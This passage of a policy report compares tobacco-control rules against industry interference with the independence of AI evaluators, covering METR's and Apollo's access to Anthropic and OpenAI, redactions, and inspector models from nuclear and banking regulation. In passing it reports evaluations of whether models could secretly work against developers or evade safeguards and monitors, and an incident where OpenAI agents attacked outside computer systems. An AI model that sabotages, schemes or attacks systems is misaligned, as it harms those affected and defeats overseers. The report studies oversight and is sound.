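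The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) is a more recent attempt to measure influence itself. It scored 100 countries, with lower scores for less interference. A research and campaign centre in Bangkok and STOP, a group that monitors the tobacco industry, produce the index with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation. Civil society groups in each country calculate the scores from public information. They answer 20 questions in seven areas, including the industry's part in making policy, its contact with officials and the government's openness about it, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Tobacco Industry Interference List Released*.

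Brunei had the best score, 14, followed by Palau with 30 and Botswana with 33. The Dominican Republic (98), Switzerland (96) and the United States (94) had the worst. Of the 90 countries with an earlier score, 46 got worse and 34 improved.

None of the bottom three has ratified the treaty. That is consistent with the treaty helping, but countries where tobacco companies are already powerful are also less likely to ratify it. Brunei's score may be due as much to its tiny legal tobacco market as to its rules.

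The scorers campaign against smoking, and different groups score different countries, so small gaps between countries mean little. Openness can also count against a government because it gives the scorers more to find. TobaccoTactics' *Launch of UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) describes how the British team used hundreds of freedom of information requests to arrive at a score of 45. Many countries have no freedom of information law.

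New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) cites the repeal of the country's smoke-free generation law as one of the main reasons. The incoming government had said that the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Lobbying may have contributed, but a government can also have its own reasons for a decision that tobacco companies like.

The index's individual cases are more informative than its scores. Uganda wrote Article 5.3 into law, yet in April 2025 a parliamentary finance committee invited British American Tobacco's local company to comment on tobacco taxes. In Slovenia, members of parliament who wanted to delay plain cigarette packets copied lobbyists' justifications into the notes to their bill. Malaysia's deputy health minister admitted that a ban on sales to anyone born in 2007 or later had been removed because of lobbying. In Ghana,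 the industry's allies approached members of parliament individually but failed to stop a tax rise.

In three of these four cases the companies went to legislators, whom health ministry rules do not bind. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) therefore recommends rules that cover parliamentarians, ministers and heads of state. The European Union has also joined the treaty, but Euronews' *Hundreds of meetings, €8 million a year* (2026) describes a large tobacco lobby in Brussels.

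### The treaty's own conferences

The treaty's members can control who attends their meetings, which they usually hold every two years. WHO FCTC (2025) lists tobacco funding or a vested interest in the industry among the grounds for refusing an organisation observer status. TobaccoTactics' *History of Interference during COP and MOP* recounts how members applied this rule to INTERPOL, the international police organisation, unanimously refusing it observer status after it had accepted money from Philip Morris International.

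The treaty's organizers have much less control over national delegations, because each government picks its own. At the 2016 conference in India, Philip Morris staff worked from a hotel an hour away and arranged secret meetings with delegates from Vietnam and other members, according to Reuters' *Inside Philip Morris' campaign to undermine efforts of the world's tobacco control*. The company also wanted delegations to include more people from outside health ministries. Reuters' *Documents reveal Philip Morris' campaign to subvert the world's anti-smoking treaty* found that the number of delegates from tax, finance and farming ministries had risen from a few dozen in 2006 to more than 100.

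The news agency worked from leaked company documents, so the company's aims are fairly clear. The rise in delegates is harder to interpret, because the treaty's scope had by then expanded to smuggling and tax, which gave governments an innocent reason to send such officials. Philip Morris replied that a regulated company has to talk to governments.

Members responded by agreeing to state that they had observed Article 5.3 when choosing their delegates, as Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021) explains. Some had wanted compulsory declarations of interest from delegations, but a voluntary system was easier to agree on, according to Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics*.

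The voluntary system did not keep companies out of the preparations for the November 2025 conference in Geneva. TobaccoTactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, citing a government web page, reports that Honduras's foreign ministry invited Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco to a meeting to coordinate the country's position. Brazilian tobacco organisations travelled to Geneva and met Brazil's ambassador to the UN after the conference refused them entry.

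Brazil nevertheless proposed stricter measures against nicotine addiction, so the industry's access did not determine Brazil's position. Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival text closer to the industry's view that e-cigarettes help smokers to quit. After hours of debate, the delegates agreed on neither and postponed the matter until 2027 (Sassmannshausen 2025, *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*). They did pass non-binding decisions on tobacco's environmental damage and the industry's legal liability.

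The conference usually decides by consensus, so a single delegation under the industry's influence can hold up a decision. If each of 160 delegations had a 2% chance of coming under that influence, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 96%. The 2% is invented, but with so many delegations, a rule has to work almost perfectly to keep them all free of influence.

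Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation that campaigns for tobacco control, called the make-up of the delegations "a bit out of control". Vital Strategies also helped to edit the interference index, so the two judgments are not fully independent. Governments also disagree sincerely about e-cigarettes, and a stalled vote does not show how much of the disagreement the industry paid for. Tobacco Reporter's *HPW Says ‘Industry Interference’ Stalled COP Decisions* notes industry representatives' argument that open discussion with everyone affected would reduce the conflict.

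UN climate conferences allow industry to attend. *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 conference in Turkey, more than 100 companies and industry groups with records of obstructing climate policy had bigger delegations than some of the most vulnerable countries. Tobacco companies are excluded from their treaty's meetings, so they have to work from hotels and through friendly governments, which costs them more and causes a scandal when someone finds out.

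Excluding companies also doesn't ensure that the other side attends. Plotnikova, Hill and colleagues (2018) warned that falling attendance and cuts in travel support for poorer countries threatened the effectiveness of the treaty's conferences.

### Who controls the test

Tobacco testing is closer to an AI evaluator's work than policy conferences are, and excluding industry from it has had to cover the people, the method and the equipment.

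One of Zeltner's cases involved a WHO adviser who took tobacco industry money. In the 1980s evidence grew that certain fungicides used on tobacco and other crops broke down into a chemical that causes cancer. A joint committee of WHO and the UN's food agency was due to decide how much was safe. CORESTA, a research organisation that the tobacco industry runs, hired a former WHO pesticide official to review the evidence, and industry scientists edited the reviews. WHO then took the same man on as a temporary adviser to the committee. Over two years CORESTA paid him nearly $100,000 for this work without telling WHO.

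In 1993 the committee set a safe level that was consistent with his reviews but not with the conclusions of the US Environmental Protection Agency. WHO's experts could not determine whether he had influenced the committee, because it kept poor records of how it reached decisions. They noted that WHO was short of money, which gave it a reason not to ask who was paying him. An AI safety institute that accepts free expert help would have the same reason not to ask who is paying for it.

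CORESTA also did much of the groundwork for the standard method of measuring tar and nicotine, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach showed in 2001 how heavily ISO's tobacco committee relied on the industry's research and staff. Under the ISO method, a machine draws a 35-millilitre puff once a minute and leaves open the tiny holes in many filters, which let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers often cover these holes with their lips or fingers and puff harder, so a cigarette with a low reading may deliver far more tar and nicotine than the reading suggests.

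Canada's health ministry developed a more intense method, which blocks the holes and draws 55 millilitres every 30 seconds, or 110 millilitres a minute instead of 35. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute used this method on 100 brands and measured between two and 26 times as much tar as with the ISO method. Neither method exactly reproduces how a person smokes, but nearly all the brands exceeded the European limits once the holes were blocked.

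The European Union's 2014 tobacco law bars the industry from owning or controlling the laboratories that verify these measurements, but it kept ISO's method. Even a fully independent laboratory could therefore follow the law and report a misleadingly low figure. AI evaluation has a similar weakness. If a company decides how hard a tester may probe a model, or which of its safeguards stay on, an honest tester can certify the model as less dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

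WHO responded by developing methods without the industry. Its Tobacco Laboratory Network, which began in 2005, consists of government, university and other laboratories independent of tobacco companies. They test the same samples, compare results and publish the procedures for anyone to use. The first procedure, published in 2012, covered intense smoking. The network is probably the most successful example of excluding the industry in tobacco control, although it could not make governments act on the results. At the 2025 conference, a measure on disclosing what tobacco products contain failed to win enough support.

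The network had one great advantage, which was that anyone can buy cigarettes. The nearest equivalent in AI is software for running tests. Britain's AI safety institute wrote its own, Inspect, and released it free in 2024. The institute therefore does not need an AI company's tools, but it still needs the company's model.

Philip Morris International developed Codentify, a system of codes on cigarette packets, and licensed it to its three main competitors. The companies promoted it to governments as a way to trace smuggled cigarettes. Critics objected that investigators had repeatedly accused these companies of supplying smugglers. In 2004 Philip Morris International had agreed to pay the European Union about $1.25 billion over 12 years to settle a dispute over smuggling, without admitting wrongdoing.

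In 2012 the treaty's members adopted a separate agreement on the illicit trade, which bars governments from delegating their tracking duties to the industry. In 2016 the companies' association passed Codentify to Inexto, an outside firm that kept the design and whose staff included people who had worked on the system at Philip Morris. Anna Gilmore and colleagues at the University of Bath later argued, partly from leaked documents, that the sale had left the industry's influence in place.

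The European Union wrote stricter tests of independence for its tracking system, which started in 2019. A firm that stores the data must have earned less than 10% of its turnover from the tobacco sector in the two years before it takes the job. Its managers must not have worked in the industry in the previous five years, and the rules on their financial interests also cover their spouses, parents and children. Each manufacturer still proposes and pays the auditor who checks its data store, though the European Commission must approve the choice.

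These rules are tougher than anything AI evaluators have adopted, and they work because plenty of general technology firms can store data. In AI, a 10% limit would have the same drawback as the 15% threshold for auditors: it would restrict small specialists but not Accenture. In September 2026, the EU's auditors found that fragmented enforcement was failing to stem the illegal tobacco trade (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks*). That doesn't show that an industry-run system would have done better.

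### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, announced that Philip Morris International would give it about $80 million a year for 12 years to fund research on ending smoking. Its head was Derek Yach, who had helped create the tobacco treaty at WHO and had co-written the critique of ISO. The foundation said its rules guaranteed independence from its donor.

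WHO said within weeks that it would not work with the foundation, and advised governments to do the same. Early in 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada promised to refuse the foundation's money. They were applying the reasoning of Article 5.3 to a body that sold no tobacco and was formally independent of the companies that did.

Their suspicion had some basis, because the company also sold heated tobacco products and stood to gain if research favoured such alternatives to cigarettes. Researchers at Bath found from the foundation's first full tax return that it had spent more on communications than on research grants in 2018. This suggests that the foundation was doing more than paying for science, though it is poor evidence about the quality of any study it funded.

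The foundation announced in 2023 that it would take no more tobacco money, and later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. It is funded mainly by investment returns on money Philip Morris had already given, according to STOP's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026). It received $5,821 in new contributions in 2025. Its grants fell from 60 in 2022 to 38 in 2025, and the amount it paid out fell by more than half.

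STOP, which campaigns against the foundation, wonders whether more researchers are refusing its grants, but a charity with almost no new income would probably cut its spending anyway. Still, the boycott seems to have denied the foundation the respectable partners and donors it needed to move beyond its origins.

The boycott also had drawbacks. If health bodies refuse all money that ever came from a company, they will turn down some useful research, and donors will have little reason to give up control of their money. These problems would be worse in AI evaluation. A ban modelled on the boycott would cover Coefficient Giving's grants if its donors' Anthropic shares counted as company money, and it might leave some evaluators with very little funding.

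### Would the same rule suit AI?

The case for copying the tobacco rule rests on how concentrated the AI industry is and how much each company has at stake. An unfavourable evaluation could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and the leading companies have the means to do everything described in Zeltner's report, including hiring officials, paying advisers and funding friendly institutes. No archive shows that they have run such a campaign. But the tobacco papers became public only after decades and many lawsuits, so a government that waited for similar proof would act very late. Fooks and colleagues hoped their findings would help limit corporate influence over climate, alcohol and food policy, so they evidently thought the approach could work outside tobacco.

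The treaty's reasoning does not transfer easily to AI, however. The guidelines justify exclusion on the ground that tobacco is addictive and deadly, and cigarettes harm people when used as intended. STOP itself calls the tobacco industry "unique and unlike any other industry". Whatever harm AI models do, they also help people write software, do research and treat disease. A company that sells them wants customers to trust them and would suffer from a disaster, so its interests partly overlap with the public's.

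AI evaluators also need far more from the companies than cigarette testers do. They may need engineers to explain how they trained a model, which safeguards were on and what went wrong during internal use.

This is a strong objection to refusing all contact with companies, but a much weaker one to excluding them from decisions about their own products. A conflict of interest can disqualify someone as a judge without being irreconcilable. Drug companies make valuable products and know more about them than anyone else. The FDA requires them to hand over their data, but any industry representative on its advisory committees has no vote.

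Copying the tobacco guidelines in full would also backfire. Under them, governments should refuse any "non-binding or non-enforceable agreements" with the industry, but the American AI safety institute got its access to unreleased models through such an agreement. Until a law gives an institute a right of access, a ban on voluntary agreements would mostly protect companies from testing. The table covers each kind of involvement separately.

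| What the company does | Tobacco guidelines | A workable rule for AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sits on the body that sets tests or danger thresholds | Barred | Bar it, but take written technical comments and publish them |
| Pays for the assessor's work | Barred | Bar direct payment once public or pooled money can replace it |
| Lends staff to the government | Barred from bodies that set or carry out policy | Bar secondments, but allow former employees after a delay |
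| Offers a voluntary agreement | Refuse | Accept for access only, and replace with a legal duty |
| Answers questions and hands over records | Required | Require it, with protection for real secrets |
| Meets officials | Only when strictly necessary, and in public if possible | Allow working meetings, and keep a public log |

Keeping companies off the bodies that set tests and thresholds would have the smallest downside of these measures, because companies could still explain in writing why they think a test is flawed. Test-setting is also where the ISO method caused harm. Barring company money would have a much larger downside, since somebody else would have to pay.

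The log of meetings would need to include what companies asked for. Fooks and colleagues found that most countries with openness rules published little more than the date, names and general topic of each meeting, so outsiders learned almost nothing about what the company had asked for. They thought letting civil society groups observe would work best. An AI safety institute could not do that when engineers are discussing a model's weaknesses, but it could publish each request a company made to change a test, threshold or report, and whether it agreed to it.

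The rule would also have to apply beyond the institute. Where health ministries shut tobacco companies out, the companies went to finance ministries and parliaments. An AI company that could not influence a test could still ask a minister to cut the institute's budget.

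## Can an evaluator be independent when the company controls access?

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company and hires nobody from it can still be unable to work without the company's permission. Unreleased models, training records and reports of internal accidents exist only on the company's computers. If the company disliked the last assessment, it can refuse the next one, agree to a smaller one, delay publication or remove evidence from the report.

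Outsiders can easily see when a company refuses an assessment, but they rarely notice when it narrows one, because no findings are published on the questions the evaluator never got to ask. Delay does more harm in AI than in slower industries. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a report published two months late describes a model that is already halfway to being replaced.

A company's control over access can affect an evaluator without any threat, because the evaluator may want access to the next model as much as a paid auditor wants next year's fee. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR acknowledged in its autumn assessment of Anthropic that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR is a good case to study because it refuses company money and publishes many of the terms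 it works under.

### From secrecy agreements to redaction rights

METR's first tests of unreleased models, on early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, took place under non-disclosure agreements. In 2024 its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that nobody should regard this work as auditing. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and the companies had made no formal promise to consider the results when deciding whether to release the models.

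METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report in which Anthropic claimed that two of its Claude models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR the report with and without redactions, along with other confidential material, but METR could not publish everything it learned. METR also warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

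In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can see that something is missing but can't tell whether it is important to the conclusions.

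METR was able to criticize Anthropic bluntly while it depended on this access. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote a second review that covered the expected changes. It published both reviews and recommended the original review.

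Three months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But METR had agreed that the risk was low, and nobody knows how Anthropic would have reacted if METR had found the model too dangerous to use.

On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the power to veto its publication. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made minor changes, mostly to wording, but did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers see only the reviews a company allowed and might never learn that it had blocked a harsher one.

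Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced different terms for a team of six METR staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that they could publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace but could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

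### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most detailed assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR asked how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI models help build their successors, models could improve faster than anyone can test them.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

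Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer to let it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks, where answers can be marked right or wrong. The table shows how much the estimates varied.

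| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's combined score on many tests, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that included other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff's informal estimate of their own productivity | About 12 times |

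The staff estimate measures something different from the others. A researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful. METR treated the estimate, which came from emoji votes on the company's chat system, as very loose evidence.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but much less certain about the 80% figure.

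AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, and attributed it to "an independent monitoring group". Many people will have heard only this summary and had to take the group's independence on trust. Even those who read the full assessment could check only part of the evidence.

### What Anthropic removed and what METR could still report

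Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR had the right to tell readers so. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Bottlenecks could stop AI R&D from continuing to accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, listed the lack of any observed bottleneck among METR's central conclusions and regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis. He accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

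Despite the redactions, readers could still see an awkward difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

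Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but many readers would have imagined a much lower figure. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the assessment team, read the published assessment and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

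This is the best evidence so far for accepting access on a company's terms. Finding the difference required reading both versions, and an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything would probably never have seen the private one.

Anthropic also narrowed the assessment. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check about halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a practical reason, but an evaluator with a legal right to the records could have continued the check. METR disclosed the change, so outsiders at least know that nobody has verified the split.

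METR also reported that the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without the same conflict reviewed their work. The review was a sensible precaution, but it could not undo any influence the job talks had on which questions the person asked in interviews.

Access can also limit what evaluators say outside their reports. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. For example, except in official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to being able to do a particular task. This rule protects secrets, and companies would be unlikely to give METR access without it. But as METR's staff learn more about the companies, they have to be more careful in public debate. Cotra avoided this problem by basing her view of the threshold on METR's published assessment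 and Anthropic's public policy.

### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 give each assessor its own task, according to OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The fourth assessor is Transluce.

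OpenAI gives the assessors what they need for each evaluation, which can include source code, training data and discussions with staff. This is less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. For example, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run and the resources it has agreed with OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

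Apollo's access is narrower than METR's was at Anthropic, but Apollo will be able to run its own tests on unreleased models and on versions saved during training. METR's autumn assessment relied on Anthropic's records and staff, and broad access to a company's documents is not obviously better than being able to test the model.

Apollo will publish two reports on its four-month pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect those conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is welcome but hard to enforce, because a company can usually find some confidential detail in a passage it dislikes.

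A more unusual restriction is that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI's argument for this rule is reasonable, since an engineer may be mistaken or speculating, and staff might talk more freely if their remarks won't appear in a report. But conversations can reveal things that nobody has written down. In METR's report on Anthropic, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. Under OpenAI's terms, METR would have needed the company's confirmation or separate evidence to publish either remark.

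The rule would matter most if an employee told Apollo that a safeguard had been off for a week and no record showed it. OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and readers would learn only that it had refused to confirm something. Apollo's right to disclose the refusal helps, but OpenAI could reduce suspicion further by promising to give Apollo a reason for each refusal.

### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

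Neither company's arrangement fully meets the five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026. The table compares those conditions with METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. Most of METR's assessment took place before Anthropic announced its new terms.

| Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control their reports | No payment; METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Apollo reports its own methods and conclusions |
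| Companies admit several evaluators, who can disagree publicly | METR has deeper access than Anthropic's other evaluators | Four assessors, each with its own task |
| Evaluators are open about their work, with limited redactions | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; limits on using staff conversations |
| Companies do not retaliate | METR noted that criticism could affect its access | Four-month pilot |
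| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Broad, but Anthropic could decline requests | Limited to what the assessment needs |

Anthropic could probably have defended many of its redactions even under the Forum's conditions, which let a company protect its intellectual property. The Forum's time limit on the redaction process would stop a company from holding up a report indefinitely. An expiry date on the redactions themselves would also be useful, because details of how Anthropic trained its models in October 2026 will be worth much less to competitors a year or two later, when researchers could still use them to check METR's judgment.

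The condition on retaliation is the hardest to enforce, because a company that doesn't renew an agreement can blame its budget, its security team or a change of plan. A longer commitment would protect evaluators better than a promise not to retaliate. If Anthropic guaranteed METR's access for three years, and an outside arbitrator decided whether Anthropic could end the agreement early, METR would have much less to fear from publishing a harsh report in the first year.

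Signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence commit to less. Anthropic, which signed it in autumn 2026, says it includes a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could partner with an evaluator and still choose the questions, limit the access and redact the answers. OpenAI says its four agreements are a way to keep its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI left out Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

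### Inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks

Supporters of embedded evaluation often point to industries where inspectors already work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Its rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and safety checks. Anthropic offers METR similar access, but a nuclear plant that refused it would break federal rules and could be fined or lose its licence.

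The rules also require the plant's owner to provide an office where nobody can see or overhear the inspectors, and they forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. METR's team at Anthropic uses equipment that the company supplied. An evaluator who suspects that the company can see which files they open may hesitate to open some of them.

Nuclear inspectors normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. A study of almost 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands supports this kind of limit. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill reported in 2016 that inspection teams found fewer violations when a member had inspected the same factory before. Factories may have improved between visits, but the researchers adjusted for several differences between factories and audits.

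METR could rotate its staff between Anthropic and OpenAI, now that it works with both. But each company would worry that its secrets might reach the other, and new staff would need time to learn the company's systems. A seven-year limit would also be too long in an industry where models' capabilities can change within months. Moving one or two people each year might be a reasonable compromise, with a ban on taking documents from one company to the other.

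Legal access and rotation haven't always been enough. In 2001 the nuclear commission's staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and wanted it shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they then let it run until mid-February 2002. Weeks after it shut down, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay. Commission headquarters made the decision, so rotating the plant's inspectors more often would not have prevented it.

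The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks, and its examiners can demand almost any record. After the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what had gone wrong. Beim's confidential 2009 report found that staff were often too deferential to the banks and afraid to contradict their own bosses. One manager told him that they "saw the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

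Beim later said that officials had asked him to remove the quotation and that he had refused. The report became public only in 2011, through a government inquiry into the crisis. The New York Fed had commissioned an outside critic and then apparently tried to remove his most embarrassing line, so companies are not the only organizations tempted to edit an outside review.

Beim's recommendations included hiring people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked as an examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and they dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used in reports in September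 2014.

In one recording, examiners discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior official had called "legal but shady". After they questioned Goldman about it, one examiner worried that they might "discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things in the future". The New York Fed had the legal power to demand the information, but its staff still worried about keeping the bank's goodwill, much as British officials did when AI companies refused to hand over model weights.

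Segarra's recordings are one employee's account of one bank, and the journalists broadcast only a small part of them. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and Goldman said it had policies on conflicts of interest. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whether the examiners had been too soft. But Beim, who had spoken to many more people, described the same deference two years before Segarra arrived.

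METR's staff have fewer protections than those examiners did. Anthropic can end their access, and no agency backs them with the power to make Anthropic act on their findings. METR also has no public budget, though its donors would presumably keep funding it if Anthropic ended its access.

METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, because it can publish. Under American law, most of what bank examiners find is confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the examiners have been too lenient. METR also reported that its team did not all agree about the main finding. At the New York Fed, according to Beim, staff who disagreed often felt pressure to conform.

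### Public evidence and the case for secrecy

Readers need less assurance about an evaluator's independence if they can examine the evidence themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She accepts that readers will have to trust an evaluator not to lie outright, but thinks they should be able to form their own view on hard scientific questions instead of having to trust the evaluator's judgment.

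Cotra thinks much of the talk about verifying companies' safety claims is premature. The claims are often too vague to confirm or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather investigators worked like scientists, developing hypotheses about a risk and looking for evidence to test them.

She expects publication to let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster progress than company employees do, could join the debate about safety standards. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

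Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its code or the instructions it gave to the AI models it used. Even so, she believes that for a careful reader of the report, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Six weeks after her essay, METR published the assessment of Anthropic, which few readers could interpret as well as she could.

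Anthropic argues that some of the evidence could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As Brinsa reports, he said the details could also show other companies how to go faster. This argument is serious even for people who distrust Anthropic's motives, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for speeding it up would increase the danger.

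But Anthropic would also gain commercially from keeping the same details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction protects the public. A second group of researchers could examine the unredacted evidence and publish whether they agree with METR, much as the Health Effects Institute's team reanalysed the confidential air pollution data. Anthropic would have to give them access too, but readers would no longer have to rely on one team's judgment. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

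Companies could also release more results in a form that reveals little about their methods. If a confidential measure of progress rose from 40 units a month to 80, an evaluator could publish the ratio of two without revealing either number or the units. Anthropic let METR publish the figure of 1.97 from its private report. A similar summary of the redacted work on bottlenecks might have shown which stage of research was slowing Anthropic down, without explaining how the company carries it out.

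## What law can compel, and the conflicts governments have themselves

Anthropic could drop one of METR's planned checks halfway through because nothing obliged it to continue. An agreement binds only the parties that sign it, and it lapses if they don't renew it.

Legislators can require every developer to open its models and records to evaluators, including a developer that has turned all of them away. They can take the choice of evaluator away from the company and forbid the evaluator to sell the company anything else, even if both want the deal. They can also punish managers who lie to evaluators or threaten them. Legislators have already tried many of these measures with financial auditors and, more recently, with auditors of social media platforms.

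### Auditors after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accountants from selling nine kinds of service to a listed company they audit, including bookkeeping, designing its financial computer systems and running its internal audits. They may still sell the company tax advice if its audit committee approves in advance. This committee, made up of directors independent of management, also hires and pays the auditor.

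The partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over to someone else after five years. An audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Managers who coerce or mislead an auditor break the law, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison.

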